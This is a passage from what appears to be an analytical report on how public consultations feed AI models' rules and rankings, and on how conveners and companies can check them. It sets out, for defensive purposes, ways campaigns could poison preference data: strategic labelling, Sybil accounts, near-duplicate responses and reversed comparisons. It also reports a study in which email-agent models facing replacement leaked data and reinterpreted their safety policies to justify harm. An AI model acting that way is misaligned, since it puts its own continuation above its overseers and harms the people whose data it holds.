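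Li and colleagues also compared three versions of a specification with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one added reasons, and one added detailed subrules to match the length of the version with reasons. In the tests, a model working as a company's email agent learned that it might be replaced and had the chance to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking data. Reasons and subrules both reduced harmful behaviour. Models trained on the rules alone sometimes reinterpreted their own safety policies to justify a harmful action. In one of the two models tested, the rate of such reasoning fell from 20 per cent with the rules alone to 12 per cent with subrules and 2 per cent with reasons.

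*SIGMA* (2026) reused the two longer specifications and found that they performed about equally well. The version with reasons reduced misalignment less after researchers cut it down to its headings. Staff who condense a consultation's result could therefore weaken a good rule without changing what it requires.

A document's effect also depends on how the model already behaves. *MedConstBench* (2026) scored ten models on medical ethics under four constitutions. Scores for respecting patients' autonomy and for justice changed the most. Scores for acting in the patient's interest hardly changed, because they were already near the top. A distorted passage would probably also have the most effect where the model has no settled behaviour, much as an added principle has the most effect where the other principles don't favour any answer.

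Contradictions make the effect even harder to predict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve models on more than 300,000 scenarios that forced a choice between values. It found contradictory principles and ambiguous passages. The models broke the specification 5 to 13 times as often in scenarios where they disagreed strongly. If a campaign adds a sentence that conflicts with an existing one, the model may follow either, and a model from another developer might resolve the same conflict differently.

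These measurements all concern whole documents or large parts of them. Li and colleagues also found that, on one model, teaching the document first no longer helped when the later training included enough worked examples. Estimating the effect of one altered sentence would require training the model with and without it, and the result might hold only for that training recipe.

### Training on rankings

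The most direct use of participants' judgements needs no written rule. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to give each response a score. Further training then teaches the chatbot to write responses that score highly. The usual formula connects the scores r(A) and r(B) to people's choices:

probability of choosing A over B = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

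When two responses have equal scores, people choose each one half the time. If response A scores one point more than the other, they choose it 73 per cent of the time, and if it scores five points more, they choose it over 99 per cent of the time.

When raters have compared every pair of responses, the resulting scores put the responses in the same order as their average win rates, as Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) explain in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*. Ranking by average win rate closely resembles the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option points for every rival a voter ranks below it. People can gain by lying under that rule, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that raters who understand it have a reason to misreport their preferences.

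Imagine that 100 participants compare three responses. All of them think C is the worst, and they prefer B to A by 51 to 49. B's average win rate is then 75.5 per cent (51 against A and 100 against C), and A's is 74.5. Now three of A's supporters pretend to think B is worse than C, while still ranking A honestly. B's win rate against C falls to 97 per cent and its average to 74, so A comes first. In an exercise like OpenAI's, where participants ranked four responses, they would only have to move a strong rival to the bottom.

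### How much one strategic labeller can do

Some newer methods estimate each person's preferences separately to treat people with different values fairly. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that two of these methods are not strategyproof. One of them, Pessimistic Social Welfare, searches for the behaviour that maximises labellers' total satisfaction.

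Their example has two labellers and two responses. Suppose, for illustration, that the first labeller cares only about warmth and the second only about accuracy. Response A scores 0.5 on both. Response B scores 0.75 for warmth and 0 for accuracy. If both labellers are honest, A provides a total satisfaction of 1 and B only 0.75, so the method chooses A. The first labeller can gain by pretending to dislike accuracy as much as they like warmth. A then appears worthless to them, its total falls to 0.5, and the method chooses B. The first labeller's real satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the honest labeller's falls from 0.5 to 0.

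The other method, MaxMin-RLHF, is designed to make the least satisfied person as satisfied as possible. A similar lie works there, because someone who pretends that A is worthless to them will look like the least satisfied person.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that a single strategic labeller can make the result of Pessimistic Social Welfare almost arbitrarily bad. The proof uses a feature that nobody cares about, such as bullet points. In the example, one labeller wants only warmth and everyone else wants only accuracy. Response A is highly accurate, while response B has no accuracy, a trace of warmth and plenty of bullet points. If the labeller who wants warmth pretends to care intensely about bullet points and nothing else, the method chooses B, which benefits only that labeller, and only slightly.

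This theorem describes an extreme worst case, in which the liar's invented preference has to be as strong as those of all the honest labellers combined. With 1,000 labellers, each honest one would express only 1/999 of the strength the method allows, while the liar would express all of it. If the others also felt strongly, the liar would have little influence. An ordinary reward model that pools everyone's comparisons also limits each person to their share of the data.

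Smaller imbalances of this kind could easily arise, though, because these methods infer how strongly people feel from how consistently they choose. Somebody who picks the response with bullet points 99 times out of 100 appears to care nearly forty times as much as somebody who picks the more accurate response 53 times out of 100. Campaign members who consistently follow instructions can therefore appear to care more than honest people, who often waver between two decent answers.

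### The price of a strategyproof method

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any method that gives labellers no reason to lie achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the possible satisfaction, where k is the number of labellers. With 1,000 labellers, that limit is one thousandth.

The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. If a voting rule can choose among three or more options and nobody can ever gain by lying, the rule must always follow one particular voter. Suppose this voter likes A best and B almost as much, and everyone else puts B first and A last. The rule still chooses A, even though B would satisfy nearly everybody. Leaving part of the decision to chance does not improve the worst case.

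Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of preferences that best explains a person's choices. The method estimates how much each labeller values each feature of a response, with a range of uncertainty. It then takes the median across labellers for each feature and chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable values within those ranges.

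Using the median instead of the average removes most of the incentive to exaggerate. If five people value a feature at −2, 1, 3, 4 and 5, the average is 2.2 and the median is 3. If the last person claims 500, the average jumps to 101.2 and the median stays at 3. A small incentive to lie remains because the method has to estimate people's preferences from a limited number of choices. This incentive shrinks as each person makes more comparisons.

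The method pays for this with data. With d features and n comparisons per labeller, and leaving out constants and minor factors, the guaranteed limit on the loss of satisfaction is

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

More labellers reduce the formula's first term but increase the second. To keep the second term unchanged when the number of labellers doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons, so the total grows eightfold. OpenAI's panel had about 1,000 people who each ranked four responses to at most 20 prompts, which gives no more than 120 pairwise comparisons per person. With those numbers, the second term is above 90 even for a single feature. Unless the constants are tiny, the guarantee is worthless for a panel of that size. The guarantee is an upper limit, so the method might do much better in practice, but Kleine Buening and colleagues report no experiments.

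The method also relies on two assumptions that are mathematically convenient but fit chatbots less well. It assumes that satisfaction is a simple weighted sum of known features, and that each feature can be changed without affecting the others. For example, training a model to be warmer may also make it less candid.

A median also does not reflect how strongly people feel. If 60 per cent mildly prefer a convenient rule and 40 per cent would suffer badly from it, the median response still supports the rule. Group-aware consensus would protect those 40 per cent if they formed their own opinion group.

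*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines other strategyproof methods, including voting separately on each issue and "random dictatorship", in which the convener adopts the preferences of one participant drawn at random. Participants gain nothing by lying, since their answers matter only if they are drawn, and then they get whatever they ask for. But a campaign that supplies 5 per cent of the participants has a 5 per cent chance of deciding the whole result.

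None of these methods stops someone from taking part many times. If 520 people value a feature and 480 dislike it, 41 negative answers from Sybil accounts are enough to turn the median negative. A strategyproof method only ensures that each participant does best by answering honestly, and a person with 41 accounts can give the same honest answer from all of them.

### Near-duplicate responses

Whoever supplies the responses can change a reward model without changing anyone's judgement. Suppose people prefer A to B 70 per cent of the time, A to C 60 per cent, and B to C 80 per cent. A wins 65 per cent of the time on average and B 55 per cent, so A ranks first. If the convener adds two near copies of C, the comparisons with C count three times. A's average falls to 62.5 per cent, B's rises to 67.5 per cent, and B ranks first. In OpenAI's exercise, a language model wrote the responses, so participants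 had no control over how varied they were.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard way of training a reward model has this weakness. They illustrate it with a simulation in which a language model answered "Describe Paris" and simulated raters who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The reward model trained on the original answers scored descriptions about romance highest. After the researchers added near copies of some answers, it scored descriptions about art highest.

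Their remedy gives each response less weight the more closely others resemble it. It represents responses as points in a space where similar texts lie close together, and a response's weight is the share of that space nearest to it. In one example, responses sit at three corners of a square, and one of them has a weight of 0.375. Adding a near copy beside it raises their combined weight only to 0.42. The researchers prove that sufficiently close copies can't change the scores much, and in the Paris simulation the scores stayed roughly the same.

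The theorem assumes many comparisons between every pair of responses, but raters often see each generated response only once. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses first, though they caution that the simulation does not show how common near copies are in practice. Grouping also requires a measure of similarity. A campaign could write ten answers that recommend the same product in different words, and a poor measure would count them as ten separate ideas.

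Even honest comparisons among varied responses lack some of the information a fair result needs. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, with just two people who disagree, no method can always recover their average preference from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data. Someone who almost always chooses A over B may like it much more or enormously more, and their choices would look nearly the same in either case.

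### A small share of bad comparisons

Other researchers make no assumption about what dishonest raters want. They assume that someone has corrupted a fraction of the data and look for methods that still learn something close to the truth. According to Kleine Buening and colleagues, some consider only reversed preferences, while others also allow changes to the responses.

The damage done by a small fraction of reversed comparisons depends on how they are distributed. If 1 per cent of all comparisons are reversed and the changes are spread evenly, a response preferred 70 to 30 will still win comfortably, and the preferred response will change only in near ties. But if a subject makes up 2 per cent of the data and all the reversals concern it, half the comparisons on that subject are reversed, and a 70 to 30 preference becomes 50 to 50. A company that checked only the overall agreement between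 its raters might see nothing unusual. These figures describe only the labels, and later training could weaken or strengthen the effect on the chatbot.

### How direct the influence is, and who could notice

| Form of the result | How participants' input acts | Kind of evidence | What outsiders can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle in a list | Through a feedback model, on a known share of comparisons | Calculated share; measured comparison of two lists | The list |
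| Passage in a long document | Through staff's wording and the training material a model generates from it | Measured effects of whole documents | The text and its earlier versions |
| Rankings | On the reward model's scores | Mostly worst-case theorems; one simulation | Little, unless the company releases the comparisons |

Rankings give participants the most direct influence on the model and leave the least text for anyone else to check. A critic who finds the phrase "least scary" in a published list can object to it, or test its effect by asking the model for a ghost story. If a campaign's raters have consistently favoured replies that mention a certain painkiller, there is no written rule about painkillers to object to. The only evidence is in the model's replies to people with headaches and in thousands of comparisons that each look like a matter of taste, so somebody would have to suspect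 the painkiller before looking for it.

A distortion written into the rules is easier to find than one in the rankings, but it may be harder to remove. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec partly so that people can tell an error from intended behaviour. If distorted rankings make a model promote a painkiller, the behaviour conflicts with the published rules, so staff who notice it have good reason to treat it as a bug. If the rules themselves favoured the painkiller, staff would not have that reason, because the model would be following them.

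## Checks between the consultation and the model

A distorted rule is easier to remove before a model has learned it than afterwards. Once voting closes, the convener can recount the votes, put the rules to other people and let outsiders repeat the calculation. The company can test the trained model before releasing it, and can refuse a rule at any point.

### Recounting without the suspicious votes

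A sensitivity test measures how much a result depends on particular votes. The convener leaves out one block of votes at a time, such as those from one hour or one recruitment source, and recalculates the result, including the opinion groups. This requires a record of every vote, when it arrived, and which link or mailing list brought each participant.

Suppose a consultation uses Anthropic's cut-off of 0.723, and two opinion groups vote on a rule that a chatbot should recommend an accountant before discussing anyone's tax return. For simplicity, the groups stay the same and the scores omit Polis's smoothing.

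| Votes counted | Agreement in A | Agreement in B | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72 of 80 | 50 of 60 | 0.75 | Passes |
| Without the busiest hour | 63 of 70 | 50 of 60 | 0.75 | Passes |
| Without a newspaper's readers | 46 of 50 | 39 of 45 | 0.80 | Passes |
| Without an accountants' association | 72 of 80 | 30 of 40 | 0.68 | Fails |

The rule passes only because of 20 people who came through the association's link. They may all be real and sincere, but staff now know which votes to examine and that the deciding votes came through a trade body with something to gain.

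Beside every selected rule, the convener can also report how few votes would change the outcome. In this example, the rule fails if group B loses ten agreements, if it gains three disagreements, or if two of its members switch from agree to disagree. The first number matters if the convener suspects fake supporters, and the second matters if it thinks opponents never heard about the consultation.

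*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a fast way to check whether removing a few votes would reverse the order of two AI models in a ranking. Testing every combination of votes is impractical when there are thousands, so the method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between the two models, removes the most influential votes, and recalculates the ranking exactly. The recalculation confirms every reversal reported, but the method can miss others. A check on about 50,000 votes took under three minutes on a personal computer.

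In a test of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two AI models, removing two of 57,477 votes changed which model came first. In both votes, a version of GPT-4 had lost to a model ranked below 40th. On MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Chatbot Arena calculates its scores with the same formula that developers use to train reward models, so a company that trained a model on participants' rankings could use the same test.

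Two votes can reverse a result without any manipulation if the top two models are almost tied. But an ordinary margin of error can't replace the test. Huang, Shen and colleagues found that rankings based on confidence intervals were also fragile, because these intervals account for random variation but not for the removal of the most influential votes.

The choice of which block of comments to remove can decide the result. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) invited comments on repealing the legal basis for net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. Emprata's *FCC Restoring Internet Freedom Docket* analysed 21.8 million comments, of which 60 per cent opposed repeal. When 7.75 million nearly identical comments from disposable email addresses were excluded, 61 per cent supported repeal. Among comments whose text appeared only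 once, about 98 per cent opposed repeal. Emprata concluded that any finding would depend on which comments the analyst considered real.

A cable industry lobbying group paid for the analysis, according to The Register (2017). A supporter of repeal could have published only the second figure and described it as the cleaned-up result, even though more than 99 per cent of the comments supporting repeal were form letters. A convener should therefore list the blocks of comments it will test before seeing the effect of removing them, and publish every recalculation.

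It should also keep the excluded responses visible. The Consultation Institute, a British organisation that advises on public consultations, criticises conveners who delete identical responses without saying so, because real people chose to send them. It questioned the removal of 3,352 emails, part of a campaign against assisted dying, from the results of a Scottish consultation. The institute is equally critical of counting each copy as independent evidence. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) avoided both mistakes in a 2026 consultation on children's lives online, which also covered AI chatbots. DSIT's *Growing up in the online world* (2026) lists 33,141 campaign responses on a separate line within the total of 116,211.

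Sensitivity tests work badly against an attacker who spreads fake participants over many days and links, because there is no obvious block of participants to remove. They also can't reveal a bias that affected everyone, such as bias from a loaded question. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published such a test of its consultation.

### Asking people who took no part

To confirm the rules, the convener puts their final wording to a new sample of people before adopting any of them. If the sample is random, an organised bloc that dominated the first round will have almost no members in it.

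The consultation on children's lives online shows what this check can reveal. The research company Savanta put the same questions to people who came through an open link and to panels designed to represent the UK. About 39,000 parents used the link, and about 5,000 were on the panel. These are some of the results in Savanta's *Children's Wellbeing Online*:

| Position | Open link | Panel |
|---|---|---|
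| Parents: AI chatbots should have a minimum age | 94% | 84% |
| Parents: social media should have a minimum age of at least 16 | 91% | 76% |
| Parents: a blanket social media ban is the best of three options | 63% | 16% |
| Ages 16 to 21: age checks would help keep them safer online | 27% | 66% |

A minimum age for chatbots had strong support through both the open link and the panel, so a convener could adopt it with some confidence. The panel reversed the open link's result on age checks. It also ranked the blanket ban last of the three options, behind a minimum age for the riskiest functions and limits on screen time, although parents using the link had ranked the ban first by a wide margin.

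The design of a confirmation can affect its result, as the two questions about social media show. When Savanta asked panel parents only about a minimum age of 16, 76 per cent agreed. When they had to rank this ban against narrower measures, only 16 per cent put it first. A yes-or-no confirmation would have approved a policy that most parents did not rank first, so the ballot should include realistic alternatives.

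Savanta filled quotas for characteristics such as region and ethnicity from people already on its research panels, so its samples were not truly random and would retain any bias in who joins such panels.

Konya and colleagues have already used confirmation for AI rules. At the end of each of their trials on Remesh, they recruited a new panel of about 1,000 Americans, who voted on every clause and on the whole policy. The policy on medical advice had 75 per cent support overall, but the separate votes revealed that four of its 11 clauses had less than 70 per cent. Under the least popular clause, which had 63 per cent support, the AI would share research but not diagnose or advise on treatment.

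The order of the questions also mattered. In each of the three trials, support for the whole policy rose after participants had voted on the individual clauses. They may have understood the policy better by then, or agreeing repeatedly may have made them reluctant to object. A convener could ask half the sample about the whole policy first and compare the two halves.

Each trial, including all three rounds of participants, took about two weeks and cost roughly $10,000, so any large AI company could afford a confirmation. These panels also used quotas, and the facilitators still decided what participants read beforehand.

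If a ballot lists only the winning rules, voters can't restore a popular rule that a few hostile votes eliminated, so the convener could add the 20 statements that came closest to the cut-off. People can also approve a rule without foreseeing what it will do in training. Few would guess that a preference for the "least scary" response might stop a model from writing a ghost story, so the ballot should show replies from models trained with and without the rule. OpenAI acknowledges that a proper check of its own proposals would have covered such effects too.

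### Rebuilding the result

In an audit, an outsider repeats the calculation from the recorded votes. This can expose programming errors, undisclosed exclusions and results that someone altered afterwards. It cannot identify fake participants, because recounting their votes gives the same totals.

Gelauff could not reproduce Polis's reported opinion groups from the published data. His recalculation matched the reported number of groups in only 70 of 112 conversations.

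The main reason is that, while voting continues, Polis starts each calculation from the map directions, group centres and number of groups that the last one produced. Gelauff calls this a warm path. K-means clustering can settle on different groups from different starting points, so early votes can influence the final groups even after later votes outnumber them. Two conversations with identical final votes could end with different groups if the votes arrived in a different order.

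Moderation can leave traces in the same way. When a convener rejects a statement, the software ignores its votes from the next calculation onwards, but earlier calculations used them and shaped the starting point for later ones. The published files contain only the final state and do not record when the software ran each calculation or when the convener rejected a statement.

Polis's random starting point explains little of the mismatch. Gelauff tried six random starts for each of 180 conversations and got identical groups 97.8 per cent of the time. He did find several bugs in the code. He also found that the database stores an agreement as −1 while the published file shows it as +1, which could mislead auditors.

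The mismatch is not evidence of tampering, but an extra group can push a rule below the pass mark. An auditor who finds three groups where the convener reported two can't currently tell whether the warm path or a dishonest convener caused the difference.

To settle the question, the auditor would need:

- every vote, with its time and any later change;
- the text of every statement, the time of each decision to show or remove it, and the reason;
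- which statement each participant saw, and the probability of its appearing;
- every change to the conversation's settings;
- the time, software version and saved state of every calculation.

Polis's exports contain the votes and statements but little else. Gelauff recommends a simpler remedy, in which conveners wait until voting ends and analyse the complete data afresh. If the convener publishes the code and the starting point, anybody can repeat the calculation. The convener should commit to a method before voting opens, since otherwise it could try several and choose the one whose groups favour its preferred rules.

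### What open data gives away

Open data lets people investigate without the convener's permission. Pew Research Center downloaded the comments on net neutrality from the FCC's public system and found nine occasions when more than 75,000 arrived in the same second. Three of these bursts supported net neutrality and the others opposed it. An analyst working for one side might have reported only the other side's bursts, but anyone could have checked that report against the public files.

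The same openness helps attackers, especially while voting continues. With access to live votes, a bloc can run the sensitivity test itself. It could find that three more "disagree" votes would make the rule about tax returns fail, and send three people to cast them. The convener can prevent this by releasing the votes only after the consultation closes. Attackers could still study the released votes to learn which tricks had worked, but they can already practise on the many past Polis conversations that anybody can download.

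Privacy is a harder problem. Ten votes with three choices each can form 59,049 patterns, so even an anonymous voting record may be unique among 1,000 participants. Somebody who knows how a colleague voted on a few statements might find that colleague's whole record, including votes on pornography or politics. The data that best exposes fake participants, such as internet addresses, also reveals the most about real participants.

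A convener could publish the votes and moderation decisions after the consultation closes, and give connection data and the exact rules for detecting fraud to an auditor who promises confidentiality. DSIT has disclosed that it looks for many responses from one internet address, repeated text and very fast completion, but not its thresholds for number and speed. An attacker learns little from this, and an auditor given the thresholds could check whether staff had applied them equally to both sides.

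### Testing the model

Before release, the company can compare a model trained on the old rules with one trained on the new rules, as Anthropic did with its two constitutions. To trace a difference to one contested rule, the company would need to train a third model on the new rules without the contested one. It could start with small models to save money, although a large model might respond to the rule differently.

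The test can detect a commercial bias if the prompts cover the right subject. Suppose a rule raises the share of replies that mention a certain brand from 10 to 15 per cent. With about 700 prompts for each model, the company would have roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. But 700 prompts about tax advice won't reveal that the model now recommends a certain painkiller more often, so some prompts should cover subjects unrelated to the rule.

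In February 2025, OpenAI published a comparison of how well its models followed the Model Spec on difficult prompts. It reported a significant improvement over its best system from the previous May. Both the Spec and the training methods had changed in between. OpenAI believed that better training accounted for most of the improvement, but the comparison could not separate the two causes without also testing a model that combined the new training with the old rules.

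More importantly, that test measured how closely a model followed the Spec, so a model that followed a distorted rule would have scored well. OpenAI's automated method for proposing changes had a similar weakness, because it favoured changes that matched participants' rankings, including any that a bloc might have supplied. To detect manipulation, OpenAI needs prompts and judges from outside the consultation.

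A staged release exposes the model to questions the testers never thought of. The company could offer it to 1 per cent of users first, compare its replies with the old model's, and expand access if nothing looks wrong. It can't rely on complaints alone, because a user who sees one painkiller recommended can't tell that the old model would have listed four.

To be able to reverse a release, the company must keep the old model ready to use, because deleting a sentence from the published rules does not change a model that has already learned it. The company also needs a record of which training material came from which rule, or it may reuse the distorted material in the next model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. A bias that affected only one subject would probably take longer to notice.

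### The company's veto

The company decides what to do with the evidence from all these checks. OpenAI is less likely to change a rule the higher that rule sits in its hierarchy of instructions. This caution protects the hard rules, which people can't override, from campaigns, but it also gives the public the least influence over them.

OpenAI also distinguishes clarifications, which fit the Spec's existing principles, from changes of principle, which do not. This distinction helps in interpreting any company's results, because a company that accepted every clarification but no change of principle could still report that it had adopted most of the public's proposals.

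A company that promises to adopt every rule that passes has no defence against a campaign that survives the earlier checks. If it can reject any rule, it can stop the campaign, but it can also reject an honest majority's rule to save money. Outsiders may be unable to tell which it has done. When OpenAI rejected more tailored political content, the risk of mass targeting was a sound reason, and LLMBase argues that participants may not fully consider such dangers in a short ranking exercise. But a company whose real concern was bad publicity could have given the same reason.

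### Reasons, limits and outside reviewers

Publishing a reason for every rejection at least stops a company from quietly dropping a request. The UK's consultation on children's lives online ran alongside seven events for young people, where the most consistent practical demand was that companies label AI-generated content. *The UK Government Asked 14,000 Children About AI. It Ignored Their Answer* (Illingworth, 2026) found that the government's response neither accepted nor rejected this demand, so readers have no explanation to dispute. They can dispute the government's explanation for letting 16- and 17-year-olds switch off new overnight limits on social media, which was that it wanted that age group to choose what worked for them.

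A complete list of proposals, with the support for each and the company's decision, would also let outsiders look for patterns. Suppose a company accepted 18 of 20 proposals that cost it nothing, but only two of 20 that would reduce its revenue. This would not prove bad faith, because the costly proposals might have been worse, but the company would have to explain the pattern as well as the individual decisions. The list should give a date for reconsidering anything the company postpones, because a proposal postponed without a date may never be reconsidered.

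The company can also set the limits of its veto in advance. It might announce that it will reject any rule that helps people build weapons or breaks the law, and adopt any other rule with at least 80 per cent support in a random confirmation sample. It could not then invent an objection after seeing a result it dislikes. But the company writes the limits, and an exclusion for anything that affects "product quality" would cover almost every rule, so critics need to see the wording before the consultation opens.

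An outside reviewer could judge whether a rejection falls within those limits. The closest model is the Oversight Board, which Meta launched in 2019 to review its decisions about content on its social networks. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, recommend that AI companies set up similar bodies, with funding the company can't withdraw, fixed terms for members, published decisions, and a requirement that the company reply publicly. Yoshino and Lemos are both members of the Board and have an interest in its reputation.

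The Board has issued more than 200 decisions. Its rulings on whether a post stays up bind Meta, but its more than 300 recommendations are only advisory. By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75 per cent of the recommendations wholly or in part. That is a respectable share, but the remaining quarter could include the changes Meta would have found most expensive. Rules for an AI model are more like those recommendations than like a ruling on one post, so a similar board for AI might have binding power over individual replies but only advisory power over the model's rules.

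A reviewer can also be independent in name only. Yoshino and Lemos credit Anthropic for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its mission and whose appointees hold a majority on the company's board. But they point out that the trust's governing agreement is secret, its trustees serve only one-year terms, and shareholders can override it in ways outsiders don't fully understand.

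A reviewer of consultations could have a narrower job than either body. It would receive the confidential fraud checks, the sensitivity tests and the company's reasons for each rejection. If the company said it had rejected a rule because a campaign had manipulated the vote, the reviewer could check the evidence without revealing the company's detection methods to future attackers.
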